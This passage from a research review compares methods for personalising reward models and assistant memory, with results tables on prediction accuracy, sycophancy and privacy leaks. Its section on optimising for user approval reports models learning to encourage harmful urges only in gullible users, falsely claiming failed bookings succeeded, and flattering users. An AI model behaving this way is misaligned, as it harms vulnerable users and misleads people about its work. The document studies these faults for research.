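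This protects the shared network better than it protects the user's vector. The generic term does not contain the user's vector, so once the shared network is fixed, the same vector minimises the loss for every α above zero. A network that gave 0.99 with the user's vector and 0.7 with the generic one would have a loss of only 0.18. Unlike the strength of shrinkage, α is the same for someone with five comparisons and someone with five thousand. A developer therefore still needs a short vector or a separate penalty to stop the user-specific part from overfitting.

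### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods, two of which do not personalise. They first measured how often users disagreed in each of their three datasets.

| Dataset | Who made the choices | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% reject the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Simulated users with opposed tastes in expertise, informativeness and style | 100% | 98% |
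| Personal-LLM | Eight existing reward models, each playing a user | 87% | 16% |
| TL;DR | Five human annotators | 49% | 27% |

Only TL;DR contains real people's choices. The simulated users are also perfectly consistent, which makes them easier to learn from than a person.

The next table gives the percentage of held-out choices each method predicted correctly with the largest training sets, which ranged from 35,000 to 100,000 comparisons.

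| Method | Personal-LLM | TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 62 | 65 | 51 |
| Pooled model | 74 | 64 | 49 |
| One model per user | 86 | 62 | 80 |
| Shared model with the user's ID in the prompt | 72 | 61 | 50 |
| Language model shown three similar past choices | 51 | 49 | 48 |
| VPL | 74 | 64 | 62 |
| GPO | 81 | 59 | 51 |
| Personalized RM | 88 | 68 | 86 |

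On P-SOUPS, Personalized RM beat the pooled model by 37 percentage points. The users' opposed preferences cancel out when pooled, so the pooled model predicts no better than chance. On TL;DR, which has human annotators, the lead was four points, and training a separate model for each user did slightly worse than pooling. Personalized RM was also the only method that beat the existing reward model on TL;DR, so training on these annotators' choices mostly made predictions worse.

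Accuracy differs widely between users, which the averages don't show. Dong and colleagues count a user as a minority user if the majority's choice matches theirs less than half the time. Personal-LLM has one such user, user 8, whose choices match the majority's 33% of the time. The table shows accuracy for this user and three others.

| Method | User 2 | User 3 | User 7 | User 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
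| Pooled model | 82 | 82 | 58 | 35 |
| One model per user | 80 | 77 | 73 | 71 |
| Personalized RM | 83 | 85 | 88 | 57 |
| GPO | 46 | 76 | 49 | 81 |

The pooled model was wrong about two thirds of the time for user 8, which is worse than chance. Training a separate model for each user doubled the accuracy for user 8 but slightly worsened predictions for users 2 and 3, whom the pooled model already served well. Personalized RM had the best average accuracy. It improved on the pooled model for seven of the eight users and equalled it for the other, but its accuracy for user 8 was 14 points below that of a separate model. Shrinkage theory predicts this loss of accuracy for atypical users. GPO served user 8 best but was worse than chance for user 2. VPL scored the same as the pooled model for every user, so its user vectors apparently had no effect on this dataset.

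Dong and colleagues then tested new users from Personal-LLM who supplied 30, 100 or 300 comparisons.

| Method | 30 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model, not adapted | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| Model of the most similar earlier user | 73 | 74 | 75 |
| Pooled model, fine-tuned on the new user | 71 | 73 | 72 |
| GPO | 83 | 85 | 85 |

Fine-tuning the pooled model on the new user's choices made it worse at predicting that user's other choices, even with 300 comparisons. The model must have overfitted to coincidences in the sample rather than to noise, because these simulated users never contradict themselves. With 100 comparisons, GPO, which had been trained to adapt to other users, matched the 85% accuracy of a separate model trained on the full dataset. But GPO was the second-worst method for the human annotators, so this result may partly reflect how predictable simulated users are.

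### Whether personalising costs safety and reasoning

Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of an existing reward model for each user. They tested these models on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with agreed right answers, which tests whether a reward model can recognise safe responses, sound reasoning and good conversation. They report that personalisation can lower safety and reasoning scores by up to 20%, a loss they call the personalisation tax. Scores fell after training on the two synthetic datasets but hardly changed after training on TL;DR.

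Their detailed scores also include pooled models trained on the same data:

| Training | Safety | Reasoning | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 92 | 84 | 96 |
| Personal-LLM, pooled | 83 | 75 | 91 |
| Personal-LLM, one model per user | 88 | 83 | 94 |
| P-SOUPS, pooled | 70 | 58 | 65 |
| P-SOUPS, one model per user | 82 | 77 | 76 |
| TL;DR, pooled | 87 | 83 | 95 |
| TL;DR, one model per user | 93 | 84 | 97 |

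In these scores, separate models lost at most 10 points on safety and 7 on reasoning. They lost 20 points only once, on ordinary chat. The pooled models lost more on every test. After training on P-SOUPS, they lost 22 points on safety and 26 on reasoning.

The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning on such preferences can damage a reward model's general judgement, but not that personalising is the cause. Contradictory labels may have done more damage than fitting one person, which would explain why the pooled model got worse by the most on the dataset with the most disagreement. Li, Bose and colleagues provide clearer evidence of a personalisation tax, because they compared the same models on the same problems and found that problem-solving accuracy dropped when the models were given a user's preferences.

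### How many answers a separate model needs

Dong and colleagues call training a separate reward model for each user a strong baseline, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues found it performed poorly. Shenfeld and colleagues used far less data, mostly between 5 and 40 answers from each person. The smallest training set in Dong and colleagues' main experiment had 1,000 comparisons, which is 125 per user even if they were divided among all eight Personal-LLM users.

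Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a separate model for each user on more data. These models needed more than 500 comparisons from one person to reach full performance, about 25 times as many as PReF. With 5 to 40 comparisons, a separate model did best when they froze the pretrained network and trained only its last layer. With 100 or more, retraining the whole network at a very low learning rate worked better. A separate model for each user can therefore be a poor choice or a strong one, depending on how much data each user has provided.

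Other results fit this explanation. Dong and colleagues' own fine-tuned models failed with 30 to 300 comparisons. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) adapted several designs to five simulated users with 50 examples each, and two designs that combine expert sub-models became less accurate after adaptation. A third, simpler design did better, which the paper attributes to an adaptation step that works better with little data. The paper's own design, which uses only a few experts at a time, gained about 2.5 points on average but lost 0.3 points for one user.

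On TL;DR, however, separate models still trailed the pooled one even with the largest training set, so the amount of data does not fully explain the gap. When people mostly agree, training a separate model for each user discards useful evidence from everyone else and gains little.

### Shared features with only a few answers

Barreto and colleagues tested the lower end of the range in more detail. They defined 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length, its share of adjectives and how often it repeats words from the prompt. Each simulated user liked or disliked each feature and always picked the response with the higher total score. Without access to these definitions, the reward model learned 32 features of its own from the choices of 60 simulated users, then adapted to 500 new ones.

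| Choices from the new user | Held-out choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None (pooled model) | 62.6% |
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

With five choices or fewer, the adapted model was less accurate than a model given no information about the user. Adapting began to help somewhere between five and ten choices, and 30 choices gave most of the benefit.

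Barreto and colleagues see the weak start as a sign of how hard the problem is, since many combinations of 13 likes and dislikes can fit a few choices. This explains why the model learns little from one choice, but not why it scores almost eight points below the pooled model, whose score a system could match by ignoring the choice. Their adaptation minimises the loss on the new user's choices and does nothing to pull the weights towards the population average. A model that started from average weights and moved away from them gradually should begin near 62%.

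Accuracy also depends on how a system learns its features. Barreto and colleagues fitted a new last layer to each user's ten choices on top of the pooled model's features, and accuracy was 62.9%, no better than without adaptation. Training the pooled model had merged the raters' opinions, so its features did not capture what people disagree about. A more flexible design, with three extra layers trained alongside the user vectors, reached 55.4% with ten choices and only 57.1% with a hundred.

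They also put ten of a user's choices into the prompts of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading models in 2024, and asked them to predict what the user would choose. Both performed at about chance. In another test, with a simulated user who cared only about helpfulness, Gemini scored 63% without examples and 62% with ten, so the models may have applied their existing standards for a good answer instead of learning from the examples. Newer language models may learn more from them.

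Larger base models do not reliably help. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a pooled reward model with 3 billion parameters predicted 71% of choices about lifestyle questions, while one with 8 billion predicted 58%. Adding a user profile also helped some base models but not others. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that a personalised model with 8 billion parameters ranked answers for new users with short histories better than a general model with 235 billion, but the rankings counted as correct came from other language models.

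### Asking for the missing comparison

After only five answers from a user, PReF outperformed a pooled model, but Barreto and colleagues' model did not yet do so. This is probably because the tasks differed. In one of the two PReF datasets, each simulated user had just two strong tastes, such as wanting concise and formal responses, so there was less to learn. PReF also adds a penalty on large weights, (β/2)‖λ‖², where λ is the user's vector, and it chooses which comparisons to show.

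To choose them, PReF keeps track of which combinations of weights the answers so far have determined. It computes

H = Σ p(1 − p) φφᵀ + βI,

where the sum covers the comparisons already shown, φ is the difference in features between the two responses and p is the predicted probability of one being preferred. It then looks for a new pair that makes φᵀH⁻¹φ as large as possible, which means a pair whose outcome the earlier answers do least to settle.

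In the tennis reader's five comparisons, the shorter answer always had the bullet points, so with only these two features, φ is (1, 1) each time. If p(1 − p) is 0.25 and β is 0.02, H has the value 2.52 in the direction where shortness and bullets go together and 0.02 in the direction where they conflict. The system's variance is therefore 126 times as large in the second direction, so it will next ask the reader to compare a short answer in plain prose with a long one that has bullets.

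In simulation, 15 comparisons chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. CAPE benefited much less from choosing its questions, perhaps because each question was directly about a single preference, so there was no risk of confusing two preferences.

The penalty amounts to an uninformed prior, and a prior based on an average person would be a better first guess. Without the penalty, results varied more between training runs.

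Shenfeld and colleagues also tried PReF on 28 volunteers, mostly graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of answers. PReF learned the person's weights from the first 15 choices, and each of the last 15 pairs set an ordinary GPT-4o answer against a personalised revision of it. The volunteers preferred the revisions 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. Some almost always chose the personalised version, while others were close to indifferent.

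This shows that the revised answers were popular, but not that they suited the individual. The volunteers never saw answers revised to fit someone else's weights or the average volunteer's. Since pooled tuning alone produced about three quarters of the improvement in the PRISM-X trial, revisions that weren't fitted to the individual could account for much of the 67%.

### Learning where to start

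Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, address the missing prior with meta reward modelling (MRM). Like PReF, it gives each user weights on shared features, here called base reward functions. But a new user's weights start from a learned vector w₀ instead of zero, and adaptation takes one small step from there:

w = w₀ − a × (gradient of the loss on the user's few choices).

The step size a limits how far the choices can move the weights, much as a prior would. During training, the system takes this step using 10% of a person's comparisons and tests the result on the other 90%. It then adjusts w₀ and the base reward functions to improve the test result.

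Cai and colleagues used real choices from 1,287 PRISM participants, with about six conversations each, and 40 TL;DR annotators. They trained on half the people, then adapted to each person in the other half using up to 50 comparisons on TL;DR or about three conversations on PRISM. The table gives accuracy for these new users.

| Method | PRISM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 64.2 | 67.8 |
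| VPL | 64.0 | 67.7 |
| GPO | 64.2 | 68.0 |
| LoRe | 63.1 | 68.6 |
| MRM, older base model | 64.9 | 69.0 |
| MRM, newer base model | 65.2 | 69.6 |

The large gains seen in the simulations did not recur. On PRISM, VPL and GPO did no better than the pooled model, and LoRe did worse. Cai and colleagues attribute this to overfitting when each person supplies little data. MRM did best on both datasets. Most of the other methods used the older base model, so the fairest estimate of MRM's lead over the pooled model is 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 on TL;DR.

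Meta-learning contributed most of that. When Cai and colleagues instead trained each PRISM user's weights independently, accuracy for new users fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, below that of the pooled model. They did not test w₀ without adaptation, so some of MRM's lead may come from better shared functions rather than what it learned about individuals. For every method they tested with varying numbers of examples, accuracy rose steadily as new users supplied more. MRM stayed ahead throughout, and LoRe improved noticeably only with the larger numbers of examples.

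Using more than two base reward functions brought no clear improvement. Multiplying a person's two weights by the same positive number never changes which response scores higher, so the system in effect learns little more than one number about each person. This could mean that people's preferences in these datasets differ in a simple way, or that a few conversations don't contain enough evidence to learn finer differences.

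MRM also gives more weight in training to users whom it predicts badly. It multiplies each person's loss L by σ((L − τ)/γ), where τ is a threshold near the middle of the group's losses and γ = 0.5. Someone whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold gets a weight of 0.73, and someone 0.5 below it gets 0.27. Removing this weighting lowered average accuracy for new PRISM users by 0.4 points and accuracy for the worst-served tenth by 0.7 points. Focusing too narrowly on the hardest tenth of users during training did not help even those users.

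With the feature in place, accuracy for the worst-served tenth was still only 37.9%. Chance alone can produce a figure this low, so it doesn't show that the model has these users' preferences backwards. If the model's true accuracy were 65% for everybody and each person had ten test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth of users would average about 37%. To find out who is really being served badly, a tester has to pick the worst-served users on one set of choices and measure their accuracy on another.

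### When the reward is the user's approval

In all these experiments, a model counts as better if it predicts more of the user's choices. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what can happen when a developer trains a language model directly on users' approval, without a separate reward model or user vectors. Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, talked to simulated users. Another language model gave a thumbs up or down on each user's behalf, and the researchers trained Llama on that feedback over several rounds.

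In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as returning to drugs. When every user approved of being encouraged to act on the urge, the model learned to encourage them within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users respond this way, while the rest approved of sound advice. The model learned to encourage the 2% and still gave the others sound advice. It distinguished the two groups by the user description in its context, which implied that the 2% were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result also held with other cues in the description.

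Personalisation made this possible. If a model treated everyone alike, encouraging harmful behaviour would lose it the approval of 98% of users, so training would discourage it from doing so. A model that can recognise the other 2% can encourage the behaviour only among them and win everyone's approval. If each person had a separate reward model, other users' disapproval would not affect the reward at all. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with user-specific models, though they did not test any.

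This is an extreme form of sycophancy, and it gets worse as the model gets better at predicting what each user will reward. It is not overfitting, because the predictions are correct, and a test on held-out thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would confirm them.

Averaging over all users hides this harmful encouragement. If these users make up 2% of the total and the model encourages them harmfully in 80% of their conversations, the overall rate is only 1.6%. A random sample of 50 users also has a 36% chance of including none of them. Standard benchmarks can miss the behaviour completely because their prompts lack the cues that trigger it. After training with 2% of such users, the model's scores on tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's.

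The obvious remedies only partly worked. Mixing safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm but improved benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In a flight-booking task, the model had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Filtering stopped the false claims, but the model began steering users away from booking instead.

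Williams and colleagues found similar harmful behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They used no real users, and both the models and the training method are now old, so the study shows that the mechanism can work but not how often it occurs in products. Later research addresses related problems. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a few ordinary users can plant false claims in a model through malicious feedback. Because the model learns from pooled feedback, this changes its answers for everyone. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) covers measuring and detecting manipulation aimed at vulnerable users.

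Detecting targeted behaviour requires a comparison between users. Williams and colleagues compared a trained model's replies to two versions of the same user that differed only in the traits that marked one as easily influenced. A developer could make a similar comparison with a personalised reward model by scoring one harmful response under many users' vectors and checking the highest scores as well as the average.

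## Tests of assistants given a profile or memory, and reports from live products

Deployed assistants mostly personalise through text added to the model's context, such as a user's profile, saved memories or past conversations. A tester can therefore ask the same model the same question with and without this text and measure how the answers differ. The question's difficulty and the model's weaknesses affect both answers, so any consistent difference comes from the added text.

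Tests that give an assistant a profile or memory seldom detect overfitting. The tester usually writes the profile, so its contents are true by definition and the model doesn't have to estimate the user's preferences. The faults that appear are mostly over-personalisation and sycophancy.

Simply comparing answers with and without a profile also leaves the cause of any change unclear. A profile makes the prompt longer, signals that the assistant is serving a particular person and often comes with an instruction to personalise. Any of these might change the answer, whatever the profile says about the user.

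### Why testers also try someone else's profile

Bhattacharjee and colleagues designed their test to rule out such explanations. They wrote 3,298 messages, each aimed at one of 953 invented people and containing a claim labelled in advance as false, contested or impossible to verify. A language model graded the replies on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flagged those that failed to challenge a claim needing correction. Its flags matched the majority human judgement on 92% of 299 sample replies.

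The 14 models answered these messages under 13 conditions. The table shows the main changes in the rate of inappropriate agreement, compared with the message alone.

| Text before the message | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matching profile | +6.97 |
| Another person's profile | Little change |
| Long conversation about science, maths and coding | −1.45 |
| Long conversation with personal content | +1.70 to +2.55 |
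| Matching profile, then the technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Matching profile, then the same person's conversation | +3.53 |

The second row is the key control, because another person's profile has the same format and also signals that the assistant is serving a particular person. That profile had little effect, so those features cannot explain the increase of 6.97 points. The increase must depend on how the profile fits the user and the message.

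Those two kinds of fit are hard to separate here, because the researchers wrote each message to suit its persona. For example, the tennis reader might claim that only tennis players get tennis elbow. That reader's profile mentions tennis, while a stranger's may mention only baking. A stricter control would use the profile of another tennis player who holds the opposite view.

Wang and colleagues came close to this in their audit of 13 models. When they reversed the preference in a profile, 94.8% of the answers switched sides, so the answers depended on the content of the preference. When they repeated 1,000 sycophantic cases under 20 sets of personal information, 57.8% showed a general tendency to sycophancy and only 5.5% depended on the particular profile. Because the sycophancy appeared for so many different users, it is poor evidence that the models fit one user too closely.

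The profile had less effect when it was further from the user's message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a 32,000-token conversation between the two. A technical conversation alone lowered agreement by 1.45 points, but agreement rose by 2.42 points when the profile came before it, so the profile still contributed 3.87 points. When the conversation was with the same person, the profile contributed only 1.82 points. The models may have given less weight to a profile so far back, or the conversation may already have included most of the information in the profile.

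All 14 models agreed more when given a matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The average increase was almost the same for high-stakes and medium-stakes claims. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it.

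The tests used invented people and messages designed to invite agreement, so the results measure how sensitive models are to a profile, and the rate in everyday use could be much lower.

### What the 13-model averages mean

Wang and colleagues tested each model with no personal information, with excerpts from past conversations, with a profile of ten attributes, and with both. They used three scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better:

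- **Relevance** measures how well an answer avoids needless personal references when the question does not depend on who is asking.
- **Useful options** measures narrowing, as the share of suitable options that the model still suggests.
- **Neutrality** measures how well an answer avoids drifting towards the user's views, or siding with a user who is clearly at fault.

The table averages their results over the 13 models.

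| Score | No personal information | Past conversations | Profile | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 100 | 95 | 51 | 54 |
| Useful options | 81 | 55 | 43 | 40 |
| Neutrality | 87 | 67 | 31 | 25 |

The paper gives average degradations of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7%, which are the gaps in percentage points between the first and last columns, not the share of answers that went wrong. The relative falls are 46%, 51% and 71%. A language model graded relevance and neutrality on a five-point scale, so the average answer lost about 1.8 grades on relevance and 2.5 on neutrality.

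The first column is a hard baseline to match, because an assistant that knows nothing about the user cannot mention personal details needlessly, so its relevance score is automatically close to 100. The neutrality score partly measures how much an answer differs from a generic one, and the user may want some of that difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that adapting to someone's mood could be a fault in a factual answer and a benefit in emotional support. When they asked people to rate how useful the answers were, the ratings did not fall in proportion to the measured changes.

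Questions with a single correct answer avoid this difficulty. On standard tests of arithmetic, common sense and general knowledge, adding a profile lowered accuracy by up to 4.3%. This drop is much smaller than the other changes, but it is harder to argue that a user might prefer it.

Models that did well on one score could do badly on another. With both kinds of information, GPT-5.4-mini scored 96.5 for relevance and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6. But GPT-5.4-mini's neutrality fell from 99.5 to 20.3, so the profile still influenced its answers even though it rarely mentioned the profile needlessly. The useful options that models left out also varied with the user's gender, age and health, which suggests stereotyping.

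The profile appears to do more harm than past conversations. However, the comparison favoured the conversations, because a preliminary step could leave them out if it classed them as unnecessary for the question, while the profile was always included.

### Histories from real people

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 students at American universities, who used a chatbot for their ordinary questions and sent 90 messages each on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum, in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

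Each model answered with no context, with a student's conversations, and with a short memory profile made from those conversations. The changes below are estimates in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
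| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

GPT 5.1 showed no significant rise in sycophancy when given either full conversations or a profile, so memory does not have to increase sycophancy. Llama 4 Scout became more sycophantic with full conversations but not with a profile, perhaps because it was poor at building profiles.

Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user. Unrelated conversations of the same length raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. For GPT 4.1 Mini, this is as large as the effect of the students' own conversations. Anyone comparing answers only with and without the history would have attributed the whole increase to personalisation. The type of unrelated text also matters, since the technical conversations in the 14-model test slightly reduced agreement.

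The study of memory profiles had no equivalent control. Its profiles came with an instruction to personalise, which Jain and colleagues suggest may have mattered more than the information about the user. The ten conflicts were the same for everyone, so most profiles probably had little to do with them. The same was true of the mismatched profiles in the other study, which had little effect, so the instruction is one possible reason the results differed. Giving models the same instruction with another student's profile would test this.

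In a second experiment, the students rated how closely explanations of ten political topics reflected their own views. Adding a student's conversations made no significant difference on average, but the explanations were closer to a student's views when the model had inferred those views more accurately. On a four-point scale, each step in accuracy added 0.20 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Overfitting would produce the opposite relationship between accuracy and closeness to the student's views.

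### When an assistant should hold back

A good assistant uses what it knows about a user in some answers and leaves it out of others. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities on 200 simulated users. The researchers had GPT-5.5 expand more than a million anonymised social-media actions, such as likes and skipped posts, into posts, messages and conversations.

The tests of restraint include general questions that need no personal information, follow-up questions where personal context would be unwelcome, and series of questions that repeatedly invite the same preference. For example, an assistant should recommend a hotel without mentioning the user's interest in cosmetic surgery. Another test checks whether the assistant exposes a sensitive event, such as a job loss or an operation, that the user has not raised.

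Each model read either the user's full history, typically around 400,000 tokens, or a summary of a few thousand tokens that it had written itself. Higher scores are better.

| Test | GPT-5.5, full history | GPT-5.5, summary | Gemini 3.5 Flash, full history | Gemini 3.5 Flash, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful personalisation in chat | 46.6 | 57.7 | 45.3 | 52.5 |
| General questions | 85.2 | 77.9 | 75.1 | 78.0 |
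| Sensitive events | 64.2 | 63.1 | 38.0 | 60.2 |
| Unwelcome personal context | 78.5 | 73.2 | 59.7 | 70.7 |
| Repeated chat questions | 96.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 | 98.2 |

The summary made both models better at useful personalisation, but it made GPT-5.5 hold back less often and Gemini more often. Gemini's rate of privacy leaks in the sensitive-event test fell from 36.6% to 6.5%.

Jiang and colleagues swapped the two models' summaries to test whether the difference arose because Gemini had written a more discreet one. GPT-5.5 did worse with Gemini's summary, and Gemini did better with GPT-5.5's, so the difference lay mainly in how each model used a summary. A memory system tested with one model may work differently with another.

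The same benchmark tests whether models still rely on a preference after it has expired, such as an interest in cruises after the holiday is over. GPT-5.5 relied on the outdated preference in about 26% of cases with its own summary and 51% with Mem0, a commercial memory product that retrieves stored facts related to the question. A search by topic will keep finding an expired preference because the topic still matches.

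Other benchmarks report much higher failure rates. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models and found median failure rates of 53% for using irrelevant memories and 97% for sycophancy. They built the test by searching for combinations of memories and questions that made several models fail, then checking that other models failed on them too. The results show that these faults are easy to provoke in almost any model, but a test built this way cannot estimate how often users encounter them.

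### What user feedback rewards

A common explanation for sycophancy is that people reward it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked this in three datasets where people had chosen between responses, by calculating how much more often people chose the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, which uses paid crowdworkers, and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from visitors to a public website. It was only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruits annotators in five countries.

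False claims provide a better test, because agreeing with a true claim is not a fault. For false claims about morals or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. People therefore did not reward unwarranted agreement in all three datasets, and a developer's choice of raters and instructions could determine whether the data encourage it.

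Training can enlarge a small bias. In another experiment, the researchers chose 20 values, such as supportiveness, because they were likely to favour agreement. For each value, they trained one small Llama model with an automated judge that rewarded it and another with a judge that rewarded its opposite. The gap in inappropriate agreement between the two sets of models grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps to 2.95 after 1,000.

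Something similar may have happened in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model, on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. The varied results across models in later studies are consistent with this.

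OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results and later called this the wrong decision.

Meta published a more detailed experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a "love" reaction, shown as a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama model with different weights on this reward, alongside fixed rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live trial, each version answered at least a million prompts.

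| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.72% | – |
| Moderate | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| High | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of replies, so the 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. They often gave one at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model learned to say goodbye even when the user had not finished, sometimes several times in a row. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

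As with the tennis reader's bullet points, the reward model had learned to give higher scores to something that merely accompanied what users liked. But this model was trained on a million examples, so a lack of data did not cause the fault.

Both companies combined feedback from many users to train one model for everyone, so these cases cannot show overfitting to an individual. They also cannot show whether a model fitted to each person would flatter that person more or less. OpenAI's account also does not separate the effect of memory from that of the pooled ratings. The cases do show that users' approval can be a misleading training target even when there is plenty of feedback.

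A model fitted to one person's reactions would have the same flawed target and far less data. If that person gave hearts mainly when saying goodbye, the model would still learn to say goodbye. At one heart per thousand replies, an average user would have to receive 20,000 replies to supply 20 hearts.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised more personalisation, including a choice of default personalities, saying that one default could not suit 500 million weekly users. If people choose a personality themselves, OpenAI doesn't have to infer their preference from ratings. This doesn't prevent sycophancy, because some people may choose the personality that agrees with them.

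### Withholding the profile

If a profile causes trouble in questions that don't need it, the obvious remedy is to leave it out. Wang and colleagues tested a simple version of this by having five models consider, before answering, whether the profile and past conversations were necessary. The table shows average scores for those models.

| Score | No personal information | Profile and conversations | With the added step |
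|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 100 | 53 | 91 |
| Useful options | 81 | 35 | 43 |
| Neutrality | 81 | 12 | 40 |

The step removed most of the needless personal references but reduced the other two faults much less. A model can stop mentioning that someone plays tennis and still narrow its suggestions because of it. These scores also don't measure whether the step removes useful personalisation, since an assistant that ignored every profile would do best on all three.

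Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) found in *OP-Bench* that adding memory to a model lowered its scores for appropriate behaviour by 26% to 61%. They tried five remedies that act after the system retrieves memories and before the model answers. Some had the model check whether each memory was relevant, and others condensed the memories. The stronger remedies improved the scores by up to 20%, but they lowered performance by up to 8.5% on a separate test of whether the assistant could recall and use a person's past conversations. Gentler remedies kept that performance stable but improved the scores by at most 6.7%. No remedy brought the scores close to those of the same model without memory.

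Better retrieval would help only partly. Hu and colleagues found that memory systems returned stored facts even when none was relevant, and that models gave memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. However, models also made mistakes when memories were closely related to the question but didn't belong in the answer.

The trade-off in adding a gate, a step that decides whether to use the profile, also depends on the user. Suppose a gate is right 90% of the time. If the profile would help with 20 of the tennis reader's next 100 questions, the gate correctly withholds it from 72 of the others and wrongly withholds it from 2 of the 20. If the profile would help with 80 of the 100, the gate correctly withholds it from only 18 questions and wrongly withholds it from 8. The same gate can therefore clearly help someone who asks about many subjects but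 be of doubtful value to someone who mostly asks about tennis.

The trade-off is more severe in some models than in others. Pulipaka and colleagues included 100 cases where a memory was needed, and found only a weak relationship between using those memories well and avoiding the other faults. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates for irrelevant memories and sycophancy, while Claude Opus 4.5 made the best use of relevant memories.

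Checking for relevance is unlikely to prevent sycophancy, because a relevant profile can still encourage agreement. If the tennis reader makes a false claim about tennis elbow, a relevance check would probably allow the profile, since it shows that the reader plays tennis. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest also excluding profiles when a task calls for factual correction or disagreement, but the assistant would then have to recognise that the claim might be wrong before deciding what to read about the user. They also suggest summarising profiles differently, but tested neither remedy.

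A gate can also control what an assistant stores. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) tests systems that decide which conversations to keep in a limited memory, based on how each person uses the assistant. When the systems were given each user's actual habits, they kept substantially more useful information than a single policy for everyone. When they had to infer those habits, two of the three methods consistently did worse than the single policy, and the third did only slightly better. Personalising memory, like personalising a reward model, can therefore do worse than treating all users the same.

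## Arguments over how far a model should follow one person

An experiment can show that a personalised model predicts someone's choices badly, but if the model predicts them well, no experiment can show that it follows the person too closely, because that judgement depends on a standard. Tests on held-out choices use the person's own later choices as the standard. A developer could instead use what the person would approve of on reflection, or what serves other people affected by the answers. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) argues that predicting more accurately what a user will accept is not enough to make a system better, because the system must also respect the user's privacy, autonomy and control.

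### A reader who wants only agreeable news

Suppose the tennis reader also gets a daily summary of political news, and 19 times out of 20 has picked the version that favours their own party. The assistant now sends only that version. Everything in it is true, but one week it leaves out a court ruling against the party's candidate.

The assistant fits the reader's later choices very well, because the reader keeps picking the favourable version. Including the ruling would probably lower the assistant's score.

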